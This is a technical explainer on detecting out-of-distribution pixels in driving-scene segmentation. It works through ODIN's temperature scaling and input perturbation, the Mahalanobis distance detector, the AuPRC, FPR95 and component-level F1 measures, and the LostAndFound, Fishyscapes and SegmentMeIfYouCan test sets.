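# Detecting out-of-distribution pixels with ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and pixel-wise gradient norms (PGN)

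## What is an out-of-distribution pixel, and how is a detector of such pixels judged?

Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image one class from a fixed list, such as road, car or sky. An out-of-distribution (OOD) pixel shows something outside the classes on which the segmentation network was trained; all other pixels are in-distribution. Because the network has no output for "none of these", it assigns an OOD pixel one of the classes it was trained on. ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and pixel-wise gradient norms (PGN) are post-hoc detectors of such pixels, meaning that they work on top of a trained network without changing its weights. ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance come from image classification, where the whole image gets a single label and is judged as a whole to be in-distribution or OOD. PGN is newer, and Maag and Riedlinger (2023) designed it for segmentation in *Pixel-wise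 Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*.

*Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Angus, Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) shows a network labelling nearly all the pixels of two storage crates as road. The image comes from LostAndFound, a collection of street scenes with stray objects on the road. Without an out-of-distribution detector, a car that planned its path from those labels alone could drive into the crates. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a network labelling a tiger as a person with high confidence. This error is less dangerous, because a car would presumably brake for either.

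### From image to class probabilities

A segmentation network passes the image through many layers. Just before the last layer it holds, for each location, a list of activations called the feature vector. The last layer takes a weighted sum of those activations for each class, and the results are the logits, the network's raw class scores. Softmax then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

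$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability becomes the pixel's label.

Training uses gradients to set the weights. A loss function measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the true label. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class. The gradient of the loss lists how much the loss would change if each weight moved by a tiny amount, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. A gradient can also be taken with respect to the image, by holding the weights fixed and computing how a result would change with each pixel value. ODIN uses a gradient with respect to the image, and PGN uses one with respect to the weights of the last layer. Both must compute their gradients at test time, when the true label is unknown.

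Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If three classes have logits 8, 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of about 98%. With logits 2, −2 and −4 it gets the same probability, although every logit is six lower. A pixel that resembles no class closely can therefore still get a confident label if it resembles one class somewhat more than the others.

### A score, a threshold and two baselines

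A detector gives each pixel an OOD score, which is higher for pixels it judges more unlike the training data. Pixels that score above a threshold are classified as OOD. If a cluster of pixels on the road ahead scores above the threshold, the planning software could slow the car or hand control to a safety driver, as Angus and colleagues suggest.

The simplest OOD score uses only the softmax output. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using the maximum softmax probability, with a lower value meaning that the input is more likely to be OOD. This can be written as the score $1 - \max_k p_k$. They found that a classifier of handwritten digits, when shown random noise, assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. But in about 90% of pairs of one real digit and one noise image, the real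 digit received the higher probability. A detector only needs to rank inputs, so the maximum probability is useful even though it is a poor measure of confidence by itself.

Softmax entropy is the other common baseline:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy depends on the whole distribution, whereas the maximum softmax probability is only its largest entry. A pixel with class probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 has the same maximum as one with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 (with natural logarithms), because the second pixel's remaining probability is spread over two classes instead of one.

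Both baselines measure uncertainty between known classes, which is only a proxy for whether a pixel is out-of-distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), points out that high entropy may also mean an ambiguous view of something familiar. This is common at borders between objects, such as a car and the road behind it, and Angus and colleagues saw high out-of-distribution scores along class boundaries in all their example outputs. The opposite error, missing an unfamiliar object because the network confidently assigns it to a known class, is worse. The maximum softmax score clearly picked out the two storage crates. But for an Indian auto-rickshaw that the network classified as a car, the entropy score was about as low as for the real cars around it, and a flooded road passed as ordinary road.

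### Unknown objects and changed scenes

Pixels can look unlike the training data for two reasons. The scene may contain an object from no known class, such as a crate, or the classes may stay the same while the weather, country, road surface or camera changes. In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the first case a semantic shift, in which the set of labels changes because new categories appear. They call the second a domain shift or covariate shift, in which the distribution of images differs between training and test but the set of labels does not. A useful detector should flag the crate but not a snow-covered road, because false alarms on snow could make the car stop unnecessarily.

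This is hard because a score usually responds to unfamiliar appearance, and both kinds of change produce it. Gao and colleagues found that detectors trained with examples of unknown objects became overly uncertain about known objects in unfamiliar domains. They also found that networks trained to be robust to new domains often missed unknown objects, sometimes more often than networks without that training. Even with both kinds of training, a car in an unusual colour or a pedestrian in unusual clothes could still get a high score. These experiments tested trained detectors, so they don't show how ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance or PGN behave, but those methods face the same difficulty.

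Researchers also differ somewhat on what a detector should flag. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, the benchmark behind two of the test sets below, count an object as anomalous only if it fits none of the training classes, so a car in a novel colour does not qualify. Maag and Riedlinger would also flag a member of a known class that looks very different from its training examples, since the network will probably mislabel it. A detection they would want on the road can therefore count as a false alarm on the benchmark. It can also be unclear whether an object belongs to a known class, such as whether a van counts as a car. Chan and colleagues handle unclear regions partly by marking them "void", which removes them from the evaluation, and partly by adding a separate task in which anything standing on the road counts as an obstacle, whether or not its class is known.

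### Three measures of a detector

Suppose a test image has 1,000 pixels that count in the evaluation, 20 of them OOD and 980 road. The OOD pixels form two objects, a crate of 16 pixels and a small block of 4. Lowering the threshold in steps might give the following results.

| Threshold | OOD pixels flagged | Road pixels flagged | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
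| Strict | 10 | 0 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Middle | 16 | 8 | 80% | 67% | 0.8% |
| Lenient | 19 | 98 | 95% | 16% | 10% |
| None | 20 | 980 | 100% | 2% | 100% |

Recall is the share of OOD pixels that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are OOD. The false positive rate is the share of in-distribution pixels that the detector flags.

AuPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall across all thresholds in one number. With only four steps, we can calculate it by multiplying the gain in recall at each step by the precision there and adding the results: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.15 × 0.16 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 73%. A perfect detector scores 100%.

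FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD pixels. Here it is 10%, and lower is better. It is the more relevant measure for safety, since it fixes the share of dangerous pixels that the detector must find and measures the false alarms that result. Even at 10%, though, 98 of the 117 flagged pixels are plain road, because road pixels are so much more numerous. Only precision shows what share of the flagged pixels are false alarms.

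Both measures count pixels, so one large object can outweigh many small ones. The component-level F1 counts objects. Chan and colleagues first turn scores into regions of connected flagged pixels, at the threshold that gives the best balance of pixel precision and recall (in the example, the middle one). For each true object they take the pixels that it shares with the flagged regions touching it and divide by the pixels in either, leaving other true objects out of the count. If the result exceeds a cutoff, the object counts as found (a true positive, TP), otherwise as missed (a false negative, FN). A flagged region is a false positive (FP) if too small a share of it lies on true objects. Then

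$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP}$$

and the final figure is an average over cutoffs from 0.25 to 0.75.

Suppose the 16 OOD pixels flagged at the middle threshold make up the whole crate. Of the eight false alarms, four form a rim along the crate's edge and the other four form two patches elsewhere on the road. The crate's overlap is 16/20, or 0.8, so it counts as found at every cutoff. The small block is a miss, and the two patches are false positives. F1 is therefore 2/(2 + 1 + 2), or 40%, even though the detector flagged 80% of the OOD pixels.

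Two features of the benchmark make detectors score better on this measure than they would on the road. The benchmark chooses the threshold using the true labels, which a car does not have. Shoeb and colleagues object that this hides how sensitive some detectors are to small changes in the threshold. By default, the benchmark also discards predicted regions smaller than 500 pixels on one test set and 50 on the other, so small, scattered false alarms are not penalized.

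### The datasets and their chance levels

Nearly all the networks in this literature are trained on Cityscapes, which was introduced in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016). Cordts and colleagues recorded it from a moving car in 50 cities, mostly German, from spring to autumn, and deliberately left out heavy rain and snow. It has 5,000 finely labelled images, 2,975 of them for training, and the 19 classes used for evaluation define what counts as known.

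Four test sets recur:

- LostAndFound, by Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Lost and Found*, consists of 112 video sequences with 2,104 labelled frames of small hazards and lost cargo on roads. It also treats children and bicycles as hazards, although both occur in Cityscapes, so Chan and colleagues use a filtered version of its test split with 1,043 images.
- Fishyscapes LostAndFound is a relabelled selection from the same recordings, with 100 public validation images and 275 hidden test images. Blum and colleagues added labels for the background, so that false alarms on buildings count as well as those on the road. The camera setup matches Cityscapes, but the scenes are side streets, industrial areas and parking lots.
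- RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images from the web, each of a different scene, with 26 types of unknown object anywhere in the picture. The objects cover between 0.5% and 40% of an image.
- RoadObstacle21 has 327 images with 31 types of obstacle, all on the road, and only the road counts. Its surfaces, light and weather vary, and include night and snow. Some papers, Maag and Riedlinger's among them, give its size as 412 because they include 85 extra images taken at night or in extreme weather.

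The share of OOD pixels differs enormously between these sets, and AuPRC cannot be read without it. Imagine a score drawn at random. At any threshold it flags the same fraction $f$ of the $P$ OOD pixels and of the $N$ in-distribution pixels, so its precision is $fP/(fP + fN) = P/(P + N)$, whatever $f$ is. The precision-recall curve is then a flat line, and the area under it is simply the share of OOD pixels, as Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, set out for classifiers in general. The pixel counts of Chan and colleagues give these chance levels:

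| Test set | OOD pixels | In-distribution pixels | AuPRC of a random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 13.83% | 82.17% | about 14% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.12% | 39.08% | about 0.3% |
| LostAndFound, test | 0.12% | 15.31% | about 0.8% |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound, validation | 0.23% | 81.13% | about 0.3% |

The two shares in each row don't add up to 100% because the remaining pixels are void. An AuPRC of 20% would be only 1.4 times the chance level on RoadAnomaly21 but about 65 times on RoadObstacle21. A random score has an FPR95 of 95% on every dataset.

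These sets are small and dated. *ClimaOoD* (2025) criticizes the early ones for their clear weather and lack of variety, and the SegmentMeIfYouCan sets for their size. They are still in use, however. *SAFe* (September 2026) presents a detector trained on Cityscapes and reports results on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks. It also reports results on ISSU, a newer and larger benchmark with its own training set. With that training set, researchers can test a network trained in the same domain and one trained on Cityscapes on the same unknown objects, which the older sets do not allow.

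## How does ODIN separate known from unknown inputs by changing the image?

ODIN ("out-of-distribution detector for neural networks") starts from the maximum softmax probability and makes two changes meant to widen the gap between the scores of known and unknown images. It divides the logits by a large number, the temperature, before applying softmax, and it alters the image slightly to raise the probability of the class the network has already chosen. Liang, Li and Srikant designed the method for image classifiers (*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, 2017).

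### The procedure

Take an image $x$ and a network with logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_N(x)$ for $N$ classes.

1. Run the image through the network and note the class $\hat y$ with the largest logit.
2. Divide the logits by the temperature $T$ and apply softmax. The probability of the chosen class is
$$S(x;T) = \frac{e^{f_{\hat y}(x)/T}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}}$$
3. Compute the gradient of $\log S(x;T)$ with respect to the image, holding the weights fixed.
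4. Move every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign:
$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$
5. Run the changed image $\tilde x$ through the network and compute its largest temperature-scaled probability.
6. Classify the image as OOD if that probability is at or below a threshold.

The OOD score is one minus the probability from step 5.

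The fourth step borrows from work on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. An attacker alters the image to lower the probability of the true class, whereas ODIN alters it to raise the probability of the predicted class and so needs no true label. The change is tiny, since the largest $\varepsilon$ that Liang and colleagues tried was 0.004, about one of the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary digital image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the detector accepts an image, ODIN keeps the network's prediction for the original image, so the alteration does not affect the label.

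### What a high temperature does to the ranking

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which class the network predicts, but it can change which of two images gets the higher score, as this example with three classes shows.

| Logits | Top probability, $T=1$ | Top probability, $T=1000$ | Average lead of the top logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0, 0 | 0.9993 | 0.3351 | 8 |
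| 8, 1, −10 | 0.9991 | 0.3361 | 12.5 |

At temperature 1, the closest rival takes most of the remaining probability if it is well ahead of the others. The score then depends mainly on the lead over the runner-up, which is 8 for the first image and 7 for the second. At temperature 1000 all three probabilities are close to a third and every rival counts about equally, so the average lead decides. (In this example the order already flips at a temperature of about 1.4.)

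The general result comes from a series expansion. Write $\Delta_i = f_{\hat y} - f_i$ for the lead of the top logit over class $i$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_{\hat y}/T}$ gives $S = 1/\sum_i e^{-\Delta_i/T}$. When $T$ is large compared with the leads, $e^{-u}$ is close to $1 - u + u^2/2$, and so

$$S \approx \frac{1}{N - \frac{N-1}{T}\,U_1 + \frac{N-1}{2T^2}\,U_2}$$

where $U_1$ is the average of $\Delta_i$ over the other classes and $U_2$ is the average of $\Delta_i^2$. The $U_2$ term shrinks faster than the $U_1$ term as the temperature rises, so in the limit the score ranks images by $U_1$ alone.

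This helps because $U_2$ makes detection worse, as Liang and colleagues found. $U_2$ equals $U_1^2$ plus the variance of the leads, so among images with the same $U_1$ it is larger where the other logits are more spread out. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, known images tended to have the larger spread. For a photograph of a dog, the logit for "cat" was close behind the one for "dog", while those for the vehicle classes were far behind. An unknown image had one high logit and the others close together. A larger $U_2$ lowers the score, so at moderate temperatures it lowers the scores of known images more than those of unknown ones, and a high temperature removes this effect.

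The explanation is plausible, since some known classes share features and others do not, but it rests on measurements from particular networks. The researchers prove only that, without the perturbation, the detection error approaches a constant as the temperature goes to infinity. In their experiments, temperatures above 100 brought little further gain.

Raising the temperature does not help with inputs that resemble no class closely, because $U_1$, like softmax itself, depends only on differences between logits.

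### Why the perturbation should help

Moving one pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient raises $\log S$ by about $\varepsilon$ times the size of that gradient. Adding this up over all the pixel values gives

$$\log S(\tilde x;T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$, the 1-norm, is the sum of the absolute values. Two images with the same score before the step will have different scores after it if their gradient norms differ.

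At high temperature the two halves of ODIN combine neatly. There $\log S$ is approximately a constant plus a fixed multiple of $U_1$, so the step simply pushes $U_1$ up. The final ranking is then roughly the ranking by

$$U_1(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x U_1(x)\|_1$$

as long as the step is small and the predicted class stays the same. In effect, ODIN adds a gradient norm to the average lead.

This follows from calculus for known and unknown images alike, and it does not imply that the known ones have larger gradients. Liang and colleagues base that claim on observation. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, known images tended to have larger gradient norms than images from most of the unknown sets, even among images with equal softmax scores, at temperatures of both 1 and 1000. They connect this with earlier findings that small perturbations can greatly change the scores of known images, but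 they do not derive why unknown images should respond less.

For all three networks trained on CIFAR-10, however, detection on one unknown set, LSUN (crop), worked best with no perturbation ($\varepsilon = 0$). This set consists of small patches cut from photographs of scenes. On other sets, too large a step made detection worse, probably because the first-order approximation stops being accurate.

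### Results on whole images

The main experiments used two image classifiers, DenseNet and Wide ResNet, trained on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The unknown images came from other collections, such as TinyImageNet, a set of everyday photographs in 200 classes. The researchers cropped or shrank these photographs to the size of the CIFAR images. Their FPR95 swaps the roles that known and unknown inputs have in the road benchmarks. It is the share of unknown images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the known ones, so lower is still better.

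| Network | Known images | Unknown images | Maximum softmax | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (crop) | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (resize) | 40.8% | 7.5% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (crop) | 38.9% | 23.4% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet (resize) | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| DenseNet | 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | the other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

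The drop from 34.7% to 4.3% made ODIN well known, but it is among the most favourable results. ODIN beat the baseline in every row, but by much less when the unknown images resembled the known ones. In the last row, where known and unknown images come from the same collection and differ only in their classes, ODIN gained three percentage points. The network's outputs for an unknown red pepper were very similar to those for a known apple. This last comparison is probably closer to the problem on the road, where an unknown object appears in the same picture as the known ones, with the same light and camera.

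Most of the headline gain seems to come from the temperature. The researchers also tuned ODIN on one unknown set and tested it on the others. When they tuned DenseNet on LSUN (crop), the best setting was temperature 1000 with no perturbation. That setting gave an error of 6.6% on TinyImageNet (crop), so the perturbation accounts only for the further drop to 4.3%. The perturbation mattered more on TinyImageNet (resize), where it cut the error from 14.9% to 7.5%. On LSUN (crop), it raised the error from 8.1% to 13.8% when the settings were tuned on any of the other sets.

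### Tuning on the unknowns

For each unknown set, Liang and colleagues used 1,000 of its images to choose the temperature and $\varepsilon$. They tried ten temperatures between 1 and 1000 and 21 evenly spaced values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.004, kept the combination with the lowest FPR95, and tested it on the remaining images. But a detector of unknown objects can't count on having a thousand examples of them in advance.

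The ODIN paper defends tuning on unknown images with a cross-tuning experiment, in which settings tuned on one unknown set are tested on another. It concludes that the choice of tuning set hardly matters, which was true for most pairs of sets. But this only shows that one unknown set can replace another. The experiment did not test what happens when there are no unknown images to tune on.

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, took up that case. They argued that the space of possible unknown images is too large to cover, so any selection of them can bias the tuning. They fixed the temperature at 1000 and chose $\varepsilon$ using known images only, by taking the value that gives those images the highest total score after the perturbation:

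$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_\varepsilon \sum_{x \in \text{known}} S(\tilde x)$$

They reasoned that if known images respond more strongly to the step, a step that raises their scores a lot should also separate them from unknown images. The criterion doesn't test whether the scores of unknown images rise just as much, so it relies entirely on the observation about gradient norms. The table compares the two ways of tuning by the share of unknown images that ODIN rejects while accepting 95% of the known ones, so higher is better. SVHN is a set of photographed street numbers.

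| Known images | Unknown images | Tuned on unknown images | Tuned on known images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet (resize) | 92.4% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.2% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet (resize) | 42.6% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 70.6% | 35.3% |

On CIFAR-10, ODIN lost nearly all of its advantage over the plain maximum softmax probability, which already rejected 47.4% of the TinyImageNet images. The comparison is imperfect because Hsu and colleagues copied the figures for the original tuning from another paper, which used the same type of network but trained it separately. Their candidate values for $\varepsilon$ may also have contributed. The list started at 0.0025, although they could halve the value they selected, while Liang and colleagues had found 0.0014 best for most sets with DenseNet on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where the best values had mostly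 been 0.002 or more, ODIN tuned without unknown images did better on TinyImageNet than ODIN with the original tuning. The method is clearly sensitive to $\varepsilon$, and known images alone are an unreliable guide to choosing it.

Hsu and colleagues also replaced the fixed temperature. Each logit in their classifier is a quotient $h_i(x)/g(x)$. The network learns both parts, and $g(x)$ acts somewhat like a temperature that depends on the input. With this change and the new way of choosing $\varepsilon$, their method rejected 95.8% of the TinyImageNet images when CIFAR-10 was the known set and 93.3% when CIFAR-100 was. But it requires training a new classifier, so it loses ODIN's main advantage, which is that it works on an existing network.

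Another experiment in the same paper helps distinguish the effect of unknown objects from that of changed scenes. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes in several styles. ODIN, tuned on known images only, rejected 15.4% of the photographs of unfamiliar classes, almost the same as the baseline's 15.3%. It rejected 31.2% of the sketches of familiar classes and 79.9% of the quick line drawings of them. ODIN therefore responded much more to a change of style than to a new kind of object. A road detector should respond more to unknown objects than to changes such as snow, though snow is a far milder change than turning a photograph into a line drawing.

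*Image based Outlier Synthesis* (Regmi, 2026) proposes i-ODIN, or "invariant ODIN", a variant that starts from the same temperature-scaled softmax and signed step as the original ODIN.

### From one score per image to one score per pixel

Temperature scaling is easy to apply to segmentation because every pixel has its own logits. The perturbation is harder to apply because a classifier produces one score, and therefore one gradient with respect to the image, while a segmentation network produces a score for every pixel, and each score depends on a whole neighbourhood of the input. Applying the best perturbation for each pixel would require a separate backward pass (which computes the gradient) and another forward pass per pixel, or about two million of each for a 2048 × 1024 Cityscapes image.

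Angus and colleagues describe a cheaper version that adds up the gradients of all the pixels and takes a single shared step:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i \nabla_x \log S_i(x;T)\Big)$$

Here $S_i$ is the top probability at pixel $i$. Sharing one step across all pixels takes only one backward pass, but the argument for the perturbation no longer holds. If pixel $i$ had its own step, it would gain about $\varepsilon$ times the 1-norm of its gradient, which is never negative. It gains less with the shared step, and may even lose.

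Suppose that brightening one spot in the image would raise the log-probability of five road pixels at a rate of 0.5 each and lower that of a neighbouring crate pixel at a rate of 1. The sum is +1.5, so the shared step brightens the spot. Confidence rises at the road pixels and falls at the crate pixel, which happens to help separate them. Next to a large object, there might instead be one road pixel among many object pixels. The shared step would then lower confidence at the road pixel, making a false alarm more likely.

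The temperature also affects how much each pixel contributes to the summed gradient. At temperature 1, the gradient of $\log S_i$ nearly vanishes for a pixel whose top probability is close to one, so uncertain pixels, including many along the borders between classes, dominate the sum. At high temperature, this weighting largely disappears, and the many confident pixels of road, sky and buildings have much more influence.

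Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the shared step helps in practice, but Angus and colleagues did not run them. Because choosing $\varepsilon$ requires OOD data, they left the perturbation out of all their tests of ODIN and of the Mahalanobis method, which has a similar step. The method they tested as ODIN is the maximum softmax probability with a temperature. They did tune the temperature on OOD images, using a held-out quarter of SUN, a varied collection of scenes that also supplied test images. They warn that this tuning gives ODIN an advantage over the other methods.

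They don't report which temperature they selected, and their evaluation method would have worked against high ones. They computed their metrics from 400 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, about 0.0025 apart. With 19 classes and a temperature of 1000, a pixel whose top logit leads the others by 20 on average scores about 0.001 lower than a pixel with no lead. Unless they rescaled the scores, nearly all the pixels would have fallen between two neighbouring thresholds.

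The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark includes the perturbation, but in the supplement Chan and colleagues give no values for ODIN's temperature $t$ or magnitude $\varepsilon$. Their formula changes each pixel according to the derivative of that pixel's score with respect to its own value. Taken literally, this would again require about one backward pass per pixel. Their reported time of 16.74 seconds per image is too short for that many passes, so they almost certainly used some form of shared gradient.

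It is also unclear how they chose the temperature and $\varepsilon$. Their results tables list ODIN among the methods that require no OOD data, although the original procedure uses such data for tuning. The settings or the code may also have changed between versions of the paper. ODIN's AuPRC on the filtered LostAndFound test set was 52.9% in the April 2021 preprint by Chan and colleagues and 51.0% in the later version, while the figures for the maximum softmax probability and the Mahalanobis distance stayed the same. ODIN's scores on this benchmark therefore come from an unspecified configuration, and a different temperature and $\varepsilon$ could give noticeably different scores.

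## How does the Mahalanobis distance turn features into a score?

Like softmax, ODIN can miss an input that resembles no class. The Mahalanobis distance, a long-established statistical measure, can be applied one step earlier in the network to measure how far a feature vector lies from those of the training data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) uses this distance to build a detector for image classifiers.

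### Distance in a stretched cloud

Suppose a network's last layer receives only two activations, and both average zero over road pixels. Each has a variance of 5, and their covariance (here, the average product of the two) is 4, so they tend to rise and fall together. The road features form a cloud stretched along the diagonal when the two activations are plotted against each other.

Now take the points (3, 3) and (3, −3). Both lie 4.2 units from the mean, and neither activation is unusual by itself in either case. But the first point lies along the cloud and the second lies across it, where road features are rare. The squared Mahalanobis distance captures this difference:

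$$d(f) = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)$$

Here $f$ is the feature vector, $\mu$ is the mean, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The distance is 2 for the first point and 18 for the second.

The same numbers follow from measuring along the cloud's own directions. Its variance is 9 along the diagonal and 1 across it. Each point has a squared ordinary distance of 18, and dividing by the variance in the relevant direction gives 18/9 = 2 and 18/1 = 18. In general,

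$$d(f) = \sum_i \frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

where $l_i$ is the displacement along the cloud's $i$-th direction and $\lambda_i$ is the variance in that direction. A small displacement therefore counts for a lot where the training features barely vary.

### One mean per class and one shared covariance

Lee and colleagues average the training features of each class $c$ to get a class mean $\mu_c$. They then subtract from every training feature the mean of its own class, and compute a single covariance matrix from all the differences:

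$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (f_i-\mu_c)(f_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $y_i$ is the label of example $i$. The OOD score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$s(f) = \min_c\, (f-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu_c)$$

If the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with this covariance, the logarithm of the density is a constant minus half the distance. The feature vector is then most probable under the nearest class, and a high score means that it is improbable under every class.

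### Does a softmax classifier imply Gaussian features?

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption with a link to softmax. Suppose the classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, and class $c$ has prior probability $\beta_c$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ given the features is proportional to

$$\beta_c \exp\!\big(\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c - \tfrac12 f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f\big)$$

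The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. The exponent is then a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of a logit. Lee and colleagues infer that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" such Gaussians.

Equal-covariance Gaussians lead to a softmax classifier, but so do many other distributions, because class probabilities depend only on the ratios between class densities. Take a single feature $f$ and two equally common classes with logits $f$ and $-f$. Gaussians with means 1 and −1 and variance 1 give these logits. Two classes confined to the range from −3 to 3, with densities proportional to $e^f$ and $e^{-f}$, give the same logits. At $f = 3.5$ the classifier is 99.9% confident in both cases, but a known input could have this value only in the Gaussian case.

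The term $f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$ cancels, so the class probabilities don't depend on it. This is a serious gap for a detector, because the term grows as a feature vector moves away from all the classes at once.

Lee and colleagues also offer experimental support. They classified images by their nearest class mean and compared the accuracy with that of softmax. With ResNet, a common image classifier, the nearest-mean method scored 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and 77.9% on CIFAR-100, while softmax scored 93.6% and 78.1%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the nearest-mean method scored 63.3% with an 18-layer ResNet, and softmax scored 68.7%. But choosing the nearest class only compares classes with each other, so the same term cancels here. The test shows that the means and covariance separate the classes well, but not that the Gaussian shape is right.

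More direct checks have found that classes often don't share a covariance. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) argues that the assumption is implausible. A softmax layer compares directions, so the features of each class tend to spread outwards from the origin in their own direction, and one covariance matrix cannot describe classes stretched in different directions.

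Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested both assumptions on ImageNet classifiers. If the features were Gaussian, high-dimensional vectors from one class would all have nearly the same length. In SwinV2-B, an accurate transformer, the lengths varied far more than that, and the variances also differed considerably between classes, so high accuracy does not guarantee that the assumptions hold. Another transformer, trained with a particular combination of augmentation and regularization, came close to satisfying both assumptions, and the Mahalanobis distance worked much better on it.

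### The two additions, and how much they contribute

The full method has two further parts. The first is an input perturbation like ODIN's, except that it moves the image so as to reduce the distance to the nearest class mean:

$$\tilde x = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, d_{\hat c}(x)\big)$$

where $\hat c$ is the nearest class.

The second is a weighted sum over layers. Lee and colleagues compute means, a covariance and a distance separately at the end of each block of the network, then weight the distances and add them up. Early layers respond to simpler patterns, and for some sets of unknown images they separated known from unknown better than the final features did. The researchers set the weights by training a logistic regression to tell known from unknown validation images.

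The table shows how much each part of the method contributes on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the unknown set. It gives the share of unknown images caught when the detector accepts 95% of the known ones.

| Method | Unknown images caught |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance alone | 54.5% |
| with perturbation | 92.3% |
| with layer sum | 91.5% |
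| with both | 96.4% |

The distance alone beats the softmax baseline but scores 32 percentage points below ODIN. The method is known for outperforming ODIN, but it does so only with the additions. Comparing ODIN with the plain distance somewhat favours ODIN, which includes a perturbation. When the distance also uses one, it leads ODIN by only about six points.

Both additions also need tuning. For the results above, Lee and colleagues used validation images from the unknown set. They also tried a version tuned without any unknown images, which used adversarial examples in their place, and concluded that the method kept its performance. For DenseNet on CIFAR-10 this was true, but the ResNet results are less reassuring:

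| Known images | Unknown images | ODIN, tuned on unknown images | Full distance, tuned on unknown images | Full distance, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.6% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 73.8% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 62.7% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 45.6% | 90.9% | 56.6% |

Lee and colleagues also state that their method beats ODIN even when only ODIN uses unknown images. That holds in the two LSUN rows but not in the two SVHN rows. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves out the weighted sum over layers because fitting the weights requires explicit OOD data.

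### Adversarial images

Lee and colleagues used the same score to detect adversarial examples. They report AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen abnormal image as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% is chance. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the full method reached 95.8% against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that fools the classifier, compared with 82.2% for an earlier detector based on distances to neighbouring examples. When the researchers tuned both detectors only on a simpler one-step attack, the full method's AUROC fell to 93.9% and the earlier detector's to 77.5%. Against a third attack, DeepFool, tuning only on the one-step attack lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 91.6% to 78.1%.

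These attacks targeted the classifier but not the detector. In a further test, the attacker knew the class means and the covariance and generated images that minimized the distance to a chosen class. The images looked like random noise, yet the network assigned them to that class. The full detector still separated them from real test images better than the other detectors did, and the researchers concluded that it was robust.

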